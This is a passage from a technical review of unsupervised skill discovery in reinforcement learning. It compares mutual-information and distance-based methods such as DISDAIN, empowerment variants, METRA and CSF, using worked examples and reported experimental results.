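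Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN on a four-room grid where the agent could reach 103 of the 104 cells in its 20 steps. They gave it 128 skills so that the 7-bit maximum would not limit the result. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room. With two decoders and a bonus for disagreement between them, agents learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. These figures are for the best 10 of 20 runs with each method. A simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well, so the test shows that exploration was the obstacle, but not that rewarding disagreement works better than rewarding novelty.

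The comparison on 57 Atari video games, with 64 skills and 40 decoders, is more informative because the agent sees images and can't just count visits. DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills on 52 games, but the gain was usually small. It exceeded 5 skills on 18 games and 10 skills on 6. Random network distillation, a standard bonus for unfamiliar images, helped on only 28 games, about what chance would give, and did harm when its weight was large. Using 40 decoders without the DISDAIN bonus helped on 35. The agent also scored more game points when it switched at random between skills learned with DISDAIN, although points had played no part in training.

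*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) objects that the first skills to reach a new region use up the bonus there, because their data make the decoders agree about it. Skills that stayed near the start then have no bonus to draw them outward, since the decoders already agree about the states they visit. Strouse and colleagues consider the fading of the bonus an advantage because a permanent bonus would distort the final skills, but it is an advantage only if the skills have spread out by the time the bonus fades.

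### Exploring before learning skills

Explore, Discover and Learn, the three-stage method of Campos and colleagues, avoids the problem by fixing the set of states before learning any skills. The first stage collects states spread as evenly as possible over the environment. If the designer can't supply these states, a separate policy explores to find them, with a reward for visiting states evenly.

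In the second stage, a type of autoencoder divides these states among the skills. One network assigns each state to a skill, and another, q(s | z), learns which states belong to skill z. No policy is involved yet, so a state needs only to be in the collection, and it doesn't matter how hard it is to reach. In the third stage, the agent learns to reach the states assigned to each skill, with the reward

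r = log q(s | z)

This reward stays fixed throughout the third stage, so the policy no longer has to learn from a changing decoder. The method also makes the skills depend less on where the agent starts. Earlier methods learned completely different skills in two corridors of the same shape when the agent started in the middle of one and at the left end of the other, while Explore, Discover and Learn learned similar skills in both. A designer can also choose which states to include. When Campos and colleagues supplied only states from the right half of a tree-shaped maze, all the skills led the agent there.

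The fixed reward used by Campos and colleagues is based on a Gaussian q(s | z), so it depends on the straight-line distance to the centre of the skill's region. An agent may get stuck behind a wall, where it is close to the centre in a straight line but far from it by any open route. In the maze with narrow passages, the method needed an additional technique to escape such traps.

The reward is also no longer a reliable estimate of the trained policy's mutual information, because H(S) is the entropy of the collected states and the policy may visit a narrower set. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) notes this dependence on a fixed state distribution. Its method, which adds skills step by step, covered more of two mazes than the methods it was compared with.

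### Tighter bounds and their data requirements

Andrew Levy of Brown University and colleagues have tried three ways to get closer to empowerment itself. *Hierarchical Empowerment* makes each skill a goal position and replaces the learned decoder with a fixed Gaussian centred on the agent's final position. The reward therefore rises as the agent gets closer to its goal, even when all the skills still overlap or the agent is somewhere it has never visited. Choi and colleagues observed in 2021 that this kind of goal-reaching objective is a lower bound on mutual information. Hierarchical Empowerment also learns how large the range of goals should be.

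The bound is the entropy of the goals plus the average log-probability of the goal under the Gaussian. Suppose an agent can reach any point on a line from −5 to 5, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. If the goals cover exactly that range and the agent reaches them all, the bound is ln 10 − 0.92, or 1.38 nats. Doubling the range to −10 to 10 adds 0.69 nats of entropy. But the agent now misses half its goals, which lowers the average log-probability by 2.08 nats, and the bound falls to about zero. The range therefore grows only as fast as the agent learns to reach the goals in it.

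*Hierarchical Empowerment* covers longer distances by stacking several such policies, each of which sets goals for the one below. With four levels, a simulated ant learned skills covering an area more than 100 times as large as in earlier work. The method needs a model of the environment's dynamics. It also assumes that the goals fill a simple box, which suits open ground better than a maze.

The second method, Skillset Empowerment, deals with the outdated decoder. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) explain in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that a standard decoder receives only the states and has to catch up whenever the policy changes. In Skillset Empowerment, the decoder also receives a description of the skills under consideration and trains on data from those skills. This tightens the bound for every candidate, and the method uses these tighter bounds to compare candidates. However,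 there may be thousands of candidates, each a policy with a small change to one parameter, and each needs its own sample of skills and final states. No robot could collect that much data between updates, so the method needs a simulator.

Latent-Predictive Empowerment, the third method, is meant to remove that requirement. It learns to predict a short code for the final state from the agent's actions, which is easier than predicting the full state. Its objective is

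(information between skills and predicted codes) − (average divergence between the code predicted from the actions and the code assigned to the state)

The first term counts different actions as different skills, even if their results are the same. The second corrects for this. In the earlier example, options a and b lead to a red room and c to a blue one. If the agent picks each option equally often and each has its own code, the first term is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Someone who sees the red room can't tell which of two codes to assign. This uncertainty is 1 bit when the agent picks a or b and zero when it picks c, so it averages 0.67 bits. Subtracting this from the first term gives 0.92 bits, which is the true mutual information between option and room.

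Levy and colleagues report that this method learned as many skills as Skillset Empowerment, which used a simulator, including in settings with images and random transitions. They show that the same set of skills maximizes both its objective and the mutual information only under certain conditions. The method also uses open-loop action sequences, so in a noisy world it may underestimate what an agent could do by reacting to what it observes, as happened with the open-loop agents on the noisy grids.

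### Whether tightness matters

If the estimate fell below the true mutual information by the same amount everywhere, the same behaviour would still earn the most reward. The gap harms exploration, making it pessimistic, because it is large in new states and small in familiar ones. Skillset Empowerment succeeded with a tighter bound, but it also changed how the agent searches for policies and relied on a simulator, so it is hard to tell how much the tighter bound helped.

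Relative variational intrinsic control is a test from the other direction, because it optimises no proper bound at all. Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, wanted skills such as "turn left" instead of "go to the corner". They train one decoder on the first and last states and another on the last state alone, and reward the difference between the probabilities that the two give the correct skill:

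r = q(z | s₀, sf) − q_abs(z | sf)

For example, an agent on a clock face might start at a random hour and have 12 skills. If skill k means "go to k o'clock", the final position alone identifies the skill, so both decoders assign it probability 1 and the reward is 0. If skill k means "move forward k hours", only the decoder that also receives the starting position can identify the skill, and the reward is 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. Ordinary variational intrinsic control would reward both sets of skills equally.

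If the reward used logarithms instead of probabilities, its average would approximate the information that the skill and the starting state share once the final state is known. The average would not be a lower bound, because errors in the second decoder raise it. A second decoder that had learned nothing would give every skill a probability of 1/12, and "go to k o'clock" would wrongly receive a reward of 0.92. Baumli and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite DADS, whose objective isn't a true lower bound either, as evidence that the lack of a bound causes no trouble in practice. They suggest that modern networks can approximate such distributions accurately enough.

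In an experiment with 16 skills on a simulated two-jointed arm, the ordinary method produced skills that each moved the arm to one fixed pose. The relative method produced skills that each turned the joints by a certain amount from wherever they were. An agent that could use the relative skills learned faster on most of six Atari games than one with ordinary skills or none, though the results were mixed and came from three runs each.

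Tschannen and colleagues tested the tightness of mutual information bounds directly, using images instead of policies. They cut pictures of handwritten digits in half and trained networks to maximize the estimated mutual information between their codes for the top and bottom halves. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the code for the top half. A linear classifier given the raw pixels was about 85% accurate.

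Tschannen and colleagues trained invertible encoders, which lose no information, so the true mutual information never changed. The estimate still rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a classifier using the codes. They then trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and its accuracy fell below that of raw pixels although the mutual information was still at its maximum. In another experiment they compared critics of different complexity. With the NWJ bound, the simplest critic gave the loosest estimate but the best codes, while the most flexible critic gave the tightest estimate but codes that barely beat raw pixels. When they trained different encoders to the same estimated value, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, clearly did better than ordinary ones.

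These results show that the architecture of the networks can matter more than the value of the bound. Unlike an image encoder, an agent has to explore, so the results can't show that a loose bound is harmless for an agent. Božić and colleagues report a similar case in reinforcement learning, where the half-cheetahs lay still even though the decoder had almost no error left.

Zheng and colleagues found that a looser reward can even be necessary. When they rewarded a simulated ant with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, it failed to discover skills. The bound combines a term for matching a movement with its own skill and a penalty for matching it with other skills. Their method, contrastive successor features, removes the penalty from the reward, so the reward is no longer guaranteed to stay below the mutual information. With this reward, the ant learned skills that covered a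 wide area.

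## 2021: What an exact maximiser would learn

With a perfect decoder, training that always found the best policies, and no estimation error, an agent would maximise the mutual information between skill and state exactly. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out what such an agent would learn in a world with finitely many states. Each of its skills would be the best policy for some task, but for many other tasks it would have no optimal skill, even with unlimited skill labels. The paper also proves that the average of the skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown task, but only if the agent can adapt in a way that no real agent does.

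### Policies as points

In a world with three states, a state distribution is three numbers that add up to 1, such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Eysenbach and colleagues represent every policy by such a point. Later steps count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

If a task gives a reward r(s) for each state, the policy's total reward is proportional to Σ ρ(s) r(s), so ρ is all that matters about the policy for that task. The same holds for rewards that also depend on actions if the state includes the previous action.

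The environment determines which points the agent can achieve. If the agent can achieve two points, it can achieve every point on the line between them by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to follow. A single policy can do the same by mixing the two policies' actions in each state according to how often each policy visits that state. The set of achievable points therefore has no dents. It is a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners.

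Total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so at least one corner always maximises it. Conversely, every corner is the best policy for some reward. A set of skills with one at each corner would therefore include an optimal policy for every task of this kind.

### Skills at the corners

The mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average state distribution ρ(s) of all the skills:

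I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D( ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s) )

An exact maximiser uses only skills at corners. Any other skill is a mixture of corners, and the agent could replace it with separate skills at those corners, drawn in the same proportions. The average wouldn't change, but the information would rise, because a mixture diverges less from the average than its parts do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, point out that this step needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence to be strictly convex, which the 2021 proof didn't mention. DIAYN's grid-world optimum, in which two skills each roam over half the cells, can be an exception because two labels can't carry more than log 2 of information.

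All the skills in use also have the same divergence from the average, and no achievable policy has a larger one. If one skill had a larger divergence than another, the agent could gain information by drawing it more often, so the information would not yet be at its maximum. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges under the same condition, when its multipliers are equal for every input still in use.

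For example, suppose an agent acts once and has three actions, each giving a different distribution over the next state. The achievable points form a triangle with one action at each corner.

| Action | Distribution over states 1, 2 and 3 | Probability at the optimum | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.310 nats |
| Second | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.310 nats |
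| Third | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.044 nats |

With the first two actions equally likely, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of the first action is

0.8 ln (0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.1) = 0.310 nats

and the second action gives the same value, so the mutual information is 0.310 nats. The third action is much closer to the average and gets probability zero. Using all three equally would reduce the information to 0.216 nats. Yet the third action is the best policy for reaching state 3, since it succeeds twice as often as either of the others.

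Adding labels doesn't make the maximiser use the third action. If the designer fixes three equally likely labels, as DIAYN would, the best arrangement still uses only two actions, one for two of the labels and the other for the remaining label. This gives 0.279 nats, compared with 0.216 nats when each label has its own action.

The fixed probabilities reduce the information slightly here, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that this can happen with any finite set of labels. In their example, one action always leads to state 2 and another leads to state 1 half the time. The best agent takes the first action 60% of the time and gets 0.223 nats, while an even split gives 0.216. A continuous label, such as a number between 0 and 1, avoids the loss because the policy can assign 60% of the range to the first action.

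### Fewer skills than corners

Eysenbach and colleagues show that an exact maximiser normally learns at most |S| distinct skills, where |S| is the number of states. Each skill's state distribution must diverge from the average state distribution by the same amount, so each skill adds one equation. There are |S| unknowns, made up of the average's |S| − 1 free coordinates and the shared divergence. The equations from |S| skills determine all of them, and a further corner would satisfy its equation only by coincidence.

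The proof rules out such coincidences by assuming that at most |S| corners lie at the same divergence from a common centre. Without this assumption, more than |S| skills can share the maximum, though |S| are always enough to reach it. The agent may also learn fewer than |S| skills. The three-action example has three states and two skills, and Eysenbach and colleagues also found fewer skills than states in some of the random three-state worlds they tested.

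There can be far more corners than skills. A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions in each state, so there are |A|^|S| such policies, and in some environments each policy has its own corner. With 10 states and 4 actions, there could be 1,048,576 corners but only 10 skills.

The limit on the number of skills is less restrictive in practice than this comparison suggests. A grid with 103 reachable cells allows about 103 skills, more than most experiments use, and a robot with continuous states has no finite limit. The selection rule matters more because it applies however many skills there are. The maximiser leaves out any corner that is closer to the average than the others, even if that corner is the only optimal policy for some task.

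Two simple changes don't solve the problem. Requiring skills to be recognisable from states and actions together raises the limit to |S| × |A|, but in one of the 2021 examples the skills still covered only three of six corners. Training a separate policy to visit each state–action pair can also miss corners. In another example, none of the resulting policies was optimal for a reward given equally for being in either of two states, because the best strategy was to stay in whichever one the agent was already in.

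In 2021 Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no practical algorithm that finds every corner. Yang and colleagues credit SFOLS, a 2022 method, as the first to do so with a finite number of skills, and propose their own method, which adds skills one at a time. Each new skill maximises its distance from the nearest mixture of the earlier ones. The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far. A corner can't be a mixture of other points, so every missing corner has a positive distance and the search continues until none is left. The method would find the third action in the example, but it needs one round of policy training per corner, which is impractical when there are a million corners.

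### The best starting point for an unknown task

The positive theorem uses the average state distribution instead of the individual skills. Suppose an agent starts with state distribution ρ, and an opponent then chooses the reward. The agent moves to a new distribution ρ* and pays

regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The regret is how much less reward ρ* earns than the best achievable policy, and the divergence penalises adaptation. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case sum of the two equals the maximum mutual information, and that the agent attains it by starting from the average state distribution of the exact maximiser's skills.

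The agent can always move to the best policy, ρ⁺. Its regret is then zero, and its only loss is the adaptation term, D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The opponent can prevent any smaller loss by setting the reward in each state to log [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)], because stopping short of ρ⁺ then adds at least as much regret as it saves in adaptation. The worst-case loss is therefore the divergence from the starting point to the furthest achievable policy. The best starting point is the centre of the smallest "ball" that contains the polytope, with divergence as the measure of distance. An older theorem of information theory shows that this centre is the average output of a channel used at capacity, and that the radius is the capacity.

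In the three-action example, an agent that starts from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) never incurs a penalty above 0.310 nats. If it started from the average of all three actions, the opponent could force a penalty of 0.315 nats. Leaving out the third action makes sense by this standard, because the agent can reach it from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) with a penalty of only 0.044 nats.

The radius is also the empowerment of the starting state when empowerment is defined over skills instead of fixed action sequences. Ji and colleagues approximated it for every cell of some small grids by drawing random rewards, finding the optimal corner for each, and running Blahut–Arimoto on those corners. On an open five-by-five grid, empowerment was highest in the centre. When some cells could be reached only with a key, an agent that sought empowerment fetched the key before going to the centre. On an eight-by-eight grid with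 a dividing wall, empowerment was highest at the opening in the wall if the discount factor gave enough weight to later steps.

### Whether a real agent can adapt this way

The theorem assumes that the agent can move directly from one state distribution to another. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this amounts to a single exact step of natural gradient descent, which here measures the size of a change by its effect on the state distribution. They call this idealised. A real agent changes the parameters of a network and must act in the environment to discover how each change affects the states it visits.

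In the three-action example, the third action is the easiest of the three to adapt to, according to the theorem. The divergence between state distributions is small, even though the change in actions is as large as it could be. But the starting policy never takes the third action, so an agent that learns only from its own experience gets no data about it. Without extra exploration, the agent would never learn that this action is the best way to reach state 3.

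Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not from the average. The divergence from either learned skill to the third action is 0.416 nats, more than nine times the divergence from the average. With this starting point, tasks that suit a learned skill require no adaptation, and reaching state 3 requires the most.

When the agent starts from its nearest skill, the skills should be spread out, but maximising information doesn't guarantee this. Yang and colleagues describe a three-state world with four corners at the same divergence from the centre. With four equally likely labels, the maximiser puts two skills at one corner and two at another, leaving the other two unused. They suggest also measuring, for each skill, how well the states reveal whether it is in use, and raising the lowest of these values. Under certain conditions this tightens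 an upper bound on the adaptation cost, but the cost itself may not fall.

Experiments with practical agents give the theorem little support. Laskin (2022), in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, calls the poor results of skill-learning methods on the URLB benchmark surprising. These results don't contradict the theorem, since the agents neither maximised the information exactly nor adapted in the idealised way, but they make the theorem a poor reason to expect such pretraining to work.

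### Choosing a skill instead of adapting

Ji and colleagues replace the idealised adaptation with an easier one, in which the agent tries its finished skills on the new task and keeps the best. They draw each state's reward independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance |S|, and prove that the best skill's reward, averaged over tasks, is at least about half the mutual information in nats.

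This guarantee is a minimum. In the three-action example, the two learned skills earn 0.684 on average, well above the guaranteed 0.15. More information also doesn't always mean more reward. Adding the third action as a skill raises the average to 0.694, although giving it any probability lowers the information.

Ji and colleagues give a more striking example, but it depends on how they scale the rewards. From one state the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From another it can reach any of three targets with probability 23/30, otherwise landing on one of the other two. The first state has more information, 0.69 nats against 0.39, but the second yields more reward by their measure, 0.95 against 0.80. They use a reward variance of 2 for the two targets and 3 for the three. With equal variances, the first state would also yield slightly more reward.

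The guarantee also requires that rewards vary equally in every direction. If tasks differ only in the reward they give for state 3, the two learned skills get the same average reward on every task, because both reach state 3 one time in ten. Choosing between them then doesn't help, even though the state provides 0.310 nats of information about which skill the agent is using.

In continuous spaces the information can grow without limit while the skills remain almost interchangeable. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of K skills leads to its own point, and all the points lie within a small distance ε of one centre. The final state identifies the skill unless the agent is observed before it has moved, so the information is γ log K. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, no two skills can differ in reward by more than 2γε, however large K is. The half-cheetahs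 that lay still in different poses had a similar problem, and better estimation would not have fixed it, because mutual information does not measure how far apart two states are.

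## 2022 to 2026: Distance-based skill discovery and the defence of mutual information

Between 2022 and 2024, Seohong Park and colleagues introduced three methods that reward skills for covering distance. Simulated robots travelled much farther with the third, METRA, than with DIAYN, which suggested that mutual information was the wrong objective. Zheng and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a bound on mutual information accounts for much of METRA. They built a simpler method that performs about as well, but the reward that trains its policy isn't a bound on mutual information.

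### What mutual information ignores

Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills, and each ends at its own point on a line. The final position identifies the skill, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, whether the points are ten metres or one centimetre apart. In general, any invertible relabelling of the states, such as shrinking a map to a hundredth of its size or shuffling its cells, leaves mutual information unchanged because the new label determines the old one.

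Noise makes mutual information depend slightly on distance. If a sensor adds Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the mutual information between the skill and the sensor reading is about 0.49 bits for two skills that end 2 centimetres apart. At 10 centimetres it is almost exactly 1 bit, and moving the skills farther apart adds practically nothing. In a simulator without noise, skills only need to differ enough for the decoder to learn to tell them apart, and the half-cheetahs that lay still in different poses already did.

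### Rewarding distance

All three methods train a network φ that maps each state to a point in a space with a few dimensions. A skill z is usually a direction in this space, written as a vector of length 1. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

This is how far the step moves the agent in the direction z. Training adjusts both φ and the policy to increase the reward. Since φ could do this just by multiplying all its outputs by a thousand, the methods limit how fast it can change:

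‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) explain in *COLLIE* that the methods differ in the distance d they use. Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery (LSD, 2022) uses the straight-line distance between states. Controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD, 2023) treats a transition as long if a learned model gives it a low probability, which directs the agent towards changes it has rarely made. METRA (2024) uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other.

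Two cells on opposite sides of a wall might be one metre apart but 40 steps apart through the nearest door. If straight-line distance in metres sets the limit, φ can separate them by at most 1, while METRA's temporal distance allows up to 40. Temporal distance also makes sense for images, where the numerical difference between two views' pixels is a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one view to the other.

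METRA applies its limit only to consecutive states:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

This is enough, because a path of 40 steps can then change φ by at most 40. The rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z

since every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A robot that lies still gets nothing, and one that paces back and forth ends up with nothing. To earn the maximum of 200 in an episode of 200 steps, the robot has to finish in a state that it could not have reached any sooner. The reward therefore also overlooks some useful behaviour. Two skills that walk full laps of a circle in opposite directions, which VALOR and DADS can both reward, earn a total of zero from METRA.

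### From a divergence to a distance

The Wasserstein dependency measure replaces the divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions, p(s, z) and p(s)p(z). Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, show how METRA's reward follows from an equivalent formula:

I_W(S; Z) = max over f of { E[f(s, z)] under p(s, z) − E[f(s, z)] under p(s)p(z) }

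Here f can be any function that changes no faster than the distance allows. METRA considers only functions of the form φ(s) · z and applies them to the final state. If the skills average to zero, the second term is zero. Subtracting φ(s₀) · z then also changes nothing on average, because the starting state doesn't depend on the skill. The result is the expected total reward.

If d is straight-line distance and two skills, z = 1 and z = −1, end ten metres apart, this objective is 5 metres. If they end one centimetre apart, it is 5 millimetres. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

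Luan and colleagues ran DIAYN, LSD and METRA on several simulated robots, with five runs for each. They divided the ground into one-unit squares, or one-unit stretches for the half-cheetah, and counted how many the skills visited. They subtracted any that the robot reached in a way the task defined as unsafe, so the scores understate the total area covered.

| Task | DIAYN | LSD | METRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
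| Ant avoiding hazardous areas | 4 | 933 | 1,179 |
| Half-cheetah avoiding flips | 9 | 71 | 187 |
| Humanoid seen as images, avoiding hazardous areas | 4 | 4 | 22 |

With DIAYN, the ant hardly left its starting point, as in an earlier test. LSD did well with the ant but failed with images, where straight-line distance is least meaningful. Luan and colleagues also tried straight-line distance in their own method, which builds on METRA, and scores roughly halved, from 1,333 to 658 on an ant task and from 216 to 104 on the half-cheetah.

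### METRA's limit holds only on average

METRA enforces its limit with a penalty. Writing v for the change φ(s′) − φ(s), it trains φ to maximise

E[v · z] + λ (1 − E[‖v‖²])

and raises the weight λ when the steps are too long. Strictly, every pair of consecutive states would need its own weight. Zheng and colleagues point out that METRA uses a single weight for all of them, so it limits only the average squared length. If half the steps have a squared length of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 1 and the penalty is zero, although half the steps break the limit.

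They proved that the best φ under this looser rule has an average squared length of exactly 1, because any slack would let φ stretch further. After training METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, they measured an average of 0.9884 over 10,000 transitions, but individual values varied widely. METRA therefore doesn't keep φ within the temporal distance, and its link to the Wasserstein measure is only approximate.

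Zheng and colleagues link it to mutual information instead. The contrastive bound on the information between a transition and its skill is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[v · z] − E[log E exp(v · z′)]

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. The second term is the penalty for matching other skills. The bound is closely related to InfoNCE, but it leaves the true pair out of the comparison and so has no log K ceiling.

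The first term is the same as METRA's. For short steps, the second is close to a simple square:

log E exp(v · z′) ≈ ‖v‖² / (2D)

where D is the number of dimensions of the skill space. With two dimensions and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. For a step of length 3, the values are 1.59 and 2.25, so the approximation is poor for long steps. Apart from a constant, METRA's penalty is this square multiplied by a different weight. For a given set of data, changing the weight only rescales the best φ. In this sense, METRA learns φ by maximising an approximate lower bound on mutual information.

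Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound and keeping the rest of the algorithm. Coverage on the ant was as good as with the original loss.

### Contrastive successor features

Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ on the contrastive bound with the penalty multiplied by 5. This is still a lower bound, because the penalty can only reduce the total, but a looser one. The extra weight keeps φ from growing indefinitely. If every movement points exactly along its skill, the ordinary bound keeps rising as φ grows, but with a weight of 5 and two dimensions, the bound is highest when the movement's length is about 0.41. In tests on the ant, weights of 2, 5 and 10 gave better coverage than weights of 1 or less.

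The policy receives the same reward as in METRA, v · z. CSF's critic network predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, known as the successor features, whereas an ordinary critic predicts the total future reward as a single number. The dot product of that vector and z gives the value of an action for the skill. CSF needs no adjustable λ and has fewer settings to tune than METRA.

The experiments covered six simulated environments, with ten runs for each method. The ant and the half-cheetah received numerical states. A four-legged robot, a humanoid, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot arm with objects in a bin received 64-by-64-pixel images. CSF explored about as widely as METRA in four of the six environments, but did much better in the bin and worse with the four-legged robot.

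Both methods can also reach a goal g without further training by choosing the skill that points towards it:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

Zheng and colleagues measured how much of the episode the robot spent at the goal, because a robot can reach its goal and then run past it. CSF did better than METRA with the ant and somewhat worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen arm. When a second policy learned to choose among the skills, the two methods again performed similarly in most tasks, and both beat DIAYN, DADS and the other methods tested. Neither worked reliably in a five-room game whose layout changed between episodes and which the agent could only partly see. CSF is quite sensitive to the number of skill dimensions, which the researchers set separately for each environment.

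### What the defence rescues

CSF is a good argument against the view that skill discovery needs the Wasserstein measure, because METRA only approximates that measure and a contrastive loss trains METRA's representation equally well. But two other experiments by Zheng and colleagues show that maximising a bound on mutual information is not enough.

In one experiment, the ant learned no skills when its policy's reward included the penalty. This may be because the penalty encourages the ant to keep still before it has learned to move in the right direction. In two dimensions, a step of length 1 at right angles to the skill earns 0 without the penalty and −0.24 with the penalty at its ordinary weight. Before training, the ant's movements have little to do with its skill, so they earn about 0 on average without the penalty and less than 0 with it. Lying still earns 0 either way.

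Zheng and colleagues interpret the reward without the penalty as a lower bound on an information bottleneck:

I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; v)

The first term rewards transitions that reveal the skill, and the second penalises the information that v retains about the transition. This interpretation is less secure than the one for φ because v is an exact function of s and s′, which makes the second term infinite when v varies continuously. The derivation replaces that term with a finite estimate that blurs nearby values together, so the result depends on the amount of blurring as well as on the information.

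The other experiment changed how the bound scores a match between a transition and a skill. One version replaced φ(s′) − φ(s) with an unrestricted network that takes s and s′ as inputs, and two others used distance-based formulas. Zheng and colleagues call the effect on performance catastrophic. Each version still defines a lower bound on the same mutual information, so that information can't be what makes CSF succeed.

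The form φ(s′) − φ(s) is probably important because its rewards cancel when the robot returns to where it started. With a network that can combine s and s′ freely, the rewards need not cancel, so the robot could collect one each time it repeated the same small, recognisable twitch, much as a DIAYN robot collects rewards for holding a pose. With the difference form and a limit on step length, the robot has to keep travelling to collect more reward.

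CSF thus still uses mutual information to train the representation, but it favours distant states because of the form of its reward, which it shares with METRA and LSD. The exact mutual information between a transition and a skill does not depend on distance, just as the information between a state and a skill does not.

### Skills that work from a new starting point

Skills that achieve good coverage in training may not be useful in other conditions. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found that a humanoid trained with METRA, always starting from the origin, followed different paths with the same skill when it started from other positions. Its policy had learned to rely on absolute position.

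The GenDa method trains an encoder to retain whatever φ leaves out. In METRA, φ mostly records where the robot is, because distant places take longest to reach. GenDa's encoder therefore mostly records the robot's posture and movement. The policy receives only this encoding and the skill, so it has much less information about the robot's location.

As φ changes during training, a stored trajectory may no longer match the skill label it was collected under, so GenDa also replaces the label with the trajectory's direction under the current φ. With relabelling alone, φ could map every trajectory to the same direction and still match the labels perfectly, so the loss includes a term that spreads the directions apart.

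The table gives the share of goals reached after a second policy had learned to choose among the skills, averaged over four runs with numerical states.

| Robot and starting position | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid, fixed | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Four-legged robot, fixed | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged robot, random | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
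| Dog, fixed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog, random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

METRA and CSF almost never succeeded from random starting positions, even with robots they could control well from a fixed start. Without the complementary encoder, GenDa still covered a lot of ground but had trouble with random starts, so the encoder accounts for much of the difference. METRA and CSF failed to learn useful skills for the dog, which has 38 action dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that their reward, like METRA's, favours large movements and hinders learning the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

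Symmetry offers another way to reuse skills. Chang and colleagues prove that if rotating the world doesn't change how it works, the Wasserstein objective has an optimal solution with the same symmetry. An agent can therefore search only policies in which rotating the state and the skill rotates the action. Once it has learned to walk east, it can walk north by rotating the skill. In tests with walking robots, their method covered more ground than a distance-based method without the symmetry. The proof assumes that the dynamics, starting states, skill probabilities and distances are all symmetric, so it may not apply where there is a wall or a slope.

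### Choosing which distances to cover

METRA's skills spread out in every direction, including dangerous ones. Luan and colleagues' method, COLLIE, multiplies the reward by a weight w(s), calculated from a few short stretches of behaviour that a teacher has labelled bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). For a new state, COLLIE measures the distance in φ to the nearest example of each kind, then averages the three label values, counting closer examples more heavily.

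If a state coincides with a bad example in φ and is 3 units from the nearest neutral and good examples, w is about 0.14, so the agent gets about a seventh of the usual reward for moving there. Judging safety by distance in φ works because φ tends to place states close together when they are only a few steps apart, and such states are often equally safe. The weight can't be negative, so COLLIE discourages the agent from entering bad areas but doesn't forbid it.

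In a task where the ant was supposed to go north, COLLIE scored 1,333 with 40 labelled stretches of 20 states each, while METRA scored −1,426 because most of the squares it visited were in forbidden directions. METRA had no access to the labels, so the comparison mainly shows how much the labels help. An earlier guided method, which trains a separate network on the labels, scored 1,307. When the ant instead had to stay within a limited area, the earlier method scored −428 and COLLIE 362. The teacher in all these tests was a program that applied fixed rules. When Luan and colleagues made labels near the boundaries random, COLLIE's score for going north fell to between 1,084 and 1,185.

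*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* returns to a DIAYN-style decoder but adds a competitive game, which replaces the unguided exploration that DIAYN relies on for variety. A robot plays against earlier versions of itself, and a high-level policy picks one of five or six skills every ten steps. The method trains the skills on the game's reward plus a small reward for being distinguishable. In a boxing game, a humanoid learned to walk, guard and punch.

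To compare these skills with those of DIAYN, DADS and METRA, the researchers had an AI model describe a video of each skill and measured how much the descriptions differed in meaning. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best alternative for the ant and the humanoid, and 28% higher for a robot arm. The other methods had no game reward, and the test used only five of the many directions available to METRA, so the result is better evidence that games help than that mutual information is a better objective than distance. It also shows that a plain mutual-information reward can be useful when something else supplies the variety.

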